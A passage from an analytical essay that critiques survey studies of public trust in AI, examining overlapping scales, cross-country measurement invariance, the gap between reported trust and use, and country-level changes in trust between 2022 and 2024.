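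In Tam and colleagues' model, trust and distrust affect the benefits people expect from products with AI, the reverse of the order in the 47-country model. Trust has a coefficient of .72 and distrust only −.08. Tam and colleagues had expected distrust to matter, partly because earlier research found that it often influences intentions more than trust does. Wording may again explain part of the gap, since the benefit and trust statements are both positive. The survey also had no scale for perceived risk. Someone who thinks businesses use AI to exploit customers may still expect AI products to save time, but would probably see more danger in buying them.

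The outcomes in this survey were attitudes to buying from businesses that use AI, approval of businesses' use of AI, and buying intentions. Perceived benefit is the only predictor of attitudes in the model and has a coefficient of .955, so the two share about 91% of their variance (.955²). Attitude explains less of the variance in its own three statements, about four fifths, so the scales clearly fail the Fornell–Larcker test. The statements "Products with AI are useful in everyday life" and "Buying from businesses that use AI is a good idea" hardly differ statistically in this sample, although they look like different opinions.

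This overlap affects the next step of the model, where attitudes have a coefficient of .58 on buying intentions and perceived benefit has one of .15. When two predictors correlate at .955, the standard errors of their coefficients are at least

√(1 / (1 − .955²)) = 3.4

times as large as they would be if the predictors were unrelated. Another 420 Australians could easily give a very different division between the two. Approval has no significant effect on intentions in the same equation, and Tam and colleagues conclude that it doesn't translate into support for the businesses. But approval overlaps heavily with perceived benefit too, so the model may simply have assigned their shared influence to the other predictors.

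### Do the scales mean the same in every country?

Comparing countries requires people in each one to understand the questions and use the numbers in the same way. Statisticians call this measurement invariance and test it in steps. They first check that the same statements belong together in each country. They then check that the loadings are equal, which makes it fair to compare coefficients. Finally, they check that people with the same level of trust give the same answers wherever they live. Only if this last check succeeds is it fair to compare averages, such as the average trust of Nigerians and Finns.

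The willingness scale in the 47-country survey includes an item about sharing information about oneself with an AI system. If people in one country fear that the government will obtain whatever they type, they might refuse to share anything even if they think the system works perfectly. That fear would make their average score lower than another country's, and would also make the item less closely related to the rest of the scale.

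Gillespie and colleagues had separate professional translators translate the questions into each language and back into English, which helps to find mistakes in wording. They also checked that the differences between countries remained when they controlled for age and education. Neither step shows that people in Japan and Colombia mean the same thing by a 5 out of 7. Colombians gave higher average ratings than Japanese respondents for both expected benefits (3.9 and 3.1 out of 5) and concern about risks (3.8 and 3.1). Colombians may expect more benefits and worry more about risks, or they may be more inclined to choose high numbers.

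People in emerging economies rate their knowledge of AI more highly than people in advanced economies do. The researchers also tested knowledge more objectively, by asking whether social media, facial recognition and virtual assistants use AI. In emerging economies, 70% were aware that they do, compared with 61% in advanced economies. In standard deviations, this gap was about half the size of the gap in self-ratings, which suggests that self-ratings exaggerate the difference in knowledge. But the right answer was "yes" all three times, so even this test favours people who tend to agree.

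The samples also differ in education, with 87% of respondents in India holding a university degree, compared with 31% in Germany. Controlling for education compares graduates with graduates, but an Indian graduate on an online survey panel may be less typical of India than a German graduate is of Germany.

These problems are more serious for rankings of countries than for the broad finding that people who expect more benefit from AI tend to trust it more. If one country's respondents choose higher numbers on every scale, that doesn't affect an analysis within that country. But the 47-country model combines all the respondents, so differences in how people in each country use the scales can influence its coefficients.

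### Using AI without trusting it

The gap between the 66% who use AI regularly and the 46% who are willing to trust it depends partly on how the researchers defined each group. They counted people who use AI every few months as regular users. Only 38% use it weekly or daily, which is less than the share willing to trust it. The 46% also excludes the 19% who are neither willing nor unwilling to trust AI. Adding them brings the total to 65%, almost the same as the share who use AI regularly.

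The correlation between trust and use, which doesn't depend on these distinctions, is .48, compared with .70 between trust and acceptance. If both trust and use followed bell curves, about 66% of people with above-average trust would use AI more than average, compared with about 34% of people with below-average trust. Trust helps predict who uses AI, but predictions about individuals will often be wrong.

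Part of the reason is that many people answered the trust questions about AI in health care or hiring, while the question about use covered any AI tool. Tam and colleagues note that researchers advise asking about attitudes and intentions toward the same thing.

People also use AI for reasons that have little to do with trust. Hungarians trust AI more than Lithuanians do (4.1 and 3.7 out of 7), but only 50% of Hungarians use it regularly, compared with 69% of Lithuanians. Half of employees across the 47 countries feel they will be left behind if they don't use AI at work. Others use AI without knowing it. Nine in ten respondents use social media, and almost half of all respondents are unaware that it involves AI.

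Using AI is also different from relying on it. An employee who asks a chatbot for a summary and then checks every line has used it without relying on it much. About two in three employees report relying on AI output without evaluating it, although employees' trust in AI at work is similar to the public's trust in AI. Reported reliance therefore seems to exceed reported trust, perhaps because employees facing deadlines don't have time to check. More than half of employees say they have made mistakes in their work because of AI.

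These measures are all people's own accounts of what they do. Researchers can observe reliance directly by asking people to make a decision, showing them an AI system's recommendation, and letting them change their minds. The switch ratio is the share of disagreements in which people adopt the system's answer. If a doctor disagrees with an AI system about ten scans and adopts its answer for six of them, the ratio is 60%. Neither Gillespie and colleagues nor Tam and colleagues observed reliance in this way, and Scharowski and colleagues' participants only watched videos. The coefficients from these surveys therefore can't show how often people who say they trust AI will follow its advice.

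The older experiments with automated controllers did record behaviour, and a model based on trust accounted for most of the changes in operators' reliance. But those researchers followed operators' trust and reliance over many trials with a single system. A national survey asks each person once about a whole class of systems, so we should expect a weaker relationship between people's answers and their behaviour.

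A single decision is also a poor test of a trust scale. Suppose trust correlates at .60 with a person's general tendency to follow an AI system's advice, and that tendency correlates at .50 with what the person does on one occasion. Trust would then correlate with the single decision at only .60 × .50 = .30. If researchers averaged each person's behaviour over many decisions, the correlation would approach .60. Scharowski and colleagues also suggest testing whether high distrust predicts reliance better than low trust does. If it did, that would be a much stronger reason to separate trust from distrust than the fit of a factor model.

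### Trust fell while use rose

Between 2022 and 2024, use of AI at work rose and willingness to rely on AI fell in the 17 countries that Gillespie and colleagues surveyed twice. The share of employees who use AI at work rose from 54% to 67%, and the share who said their organisation uses it rose from 34% to 71%. If trust were the main influence on use, the two should have moved in the same direction.

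This doesn't show that trust has no effect on use. ChatGPT was released between the two surveys, and free, convenient tools can raise use even if people trust them less than they trusted AI before. The trends in trust and use also cover different kinds of AI. To make the two years comparable, the researchers based the trend in trust on AI in general, health care AI and AI in hiring, and left out generative AI because they hadn't asked about it in 2022. The growth in use at work mainly involved general-purpose generative tools. People may have lost some trust in AI in health care and hiring while learning to use chatbots.

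The model of trust is easier to test against the changes in each country. It predicts that trust should fall most where concern about risks rises or ratings of laws fall. The table shows seven of the 17 countries. Willingness and ratings of laws are scored from 1 to 7, and worry and concern about risks are scored from 1 to 5.

| Country | Willingness to rely on AI | Concern about risks | Worry about AI | Rating of current laws |
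|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | −0.7 | +0.1 | +0.3 | +0.2 |
| Germany | −0.6 | +0.4 | +0.4 | −0.4 |
| Brazil | −0.6 | +0.1 | +0.6 | 0.0 |
| Netherlands | −0.4 | +0.4 | +0.6 | 0.0 |
| China | −0.4 | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Estonia | −0.1 | +0.2 | +0.6 | +0.2 |
| South Korea | 0.0 | 0.0 | +0.2 | +0.6 |

Germany fits the model well. Japan doesn't, because willingness to rely on AI fell more there than in any other country, while concern barely changed and ratings of the laws improved. In South Korea, ratings of the laws rose by far the most and more people felt excited about AI, but willingness to rely on it stayed the same.

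Across all 17 countries, the change in willingness correlates at −.29 with the change in concern about risks, at +.30 with the change in ratings of the law, and at +.05 with the change in worry. The first two have the signs the model predicts, but with so few countries, none of the three is distinguishable from zero. The published averages are rounded to one decimal place, which adds error to such small changes.

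Perceived trustworthiness follows the model more closely. Its change correlates at .72 with the change in ratings of the law, and even with only 17 countries the 95% interval (about .37 to .89) excludes zero. Better laws may first convince people that AI is safe, with willingness to rely on it coming later. Alternatively, the answers may move together because the statements are so similar ("the current law helps ensure the use of AI is safe" and "AI applications are safe and secure to use"). The contrast between .72 and .30 is fragile, though, because leaving out Japan alone would raise the .30 to about .50.

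The two surveys questioned different people, so even Germany's good fit is only a match between averages. Concern there could have risen mostly among older people while trust fell mostly among younger people.
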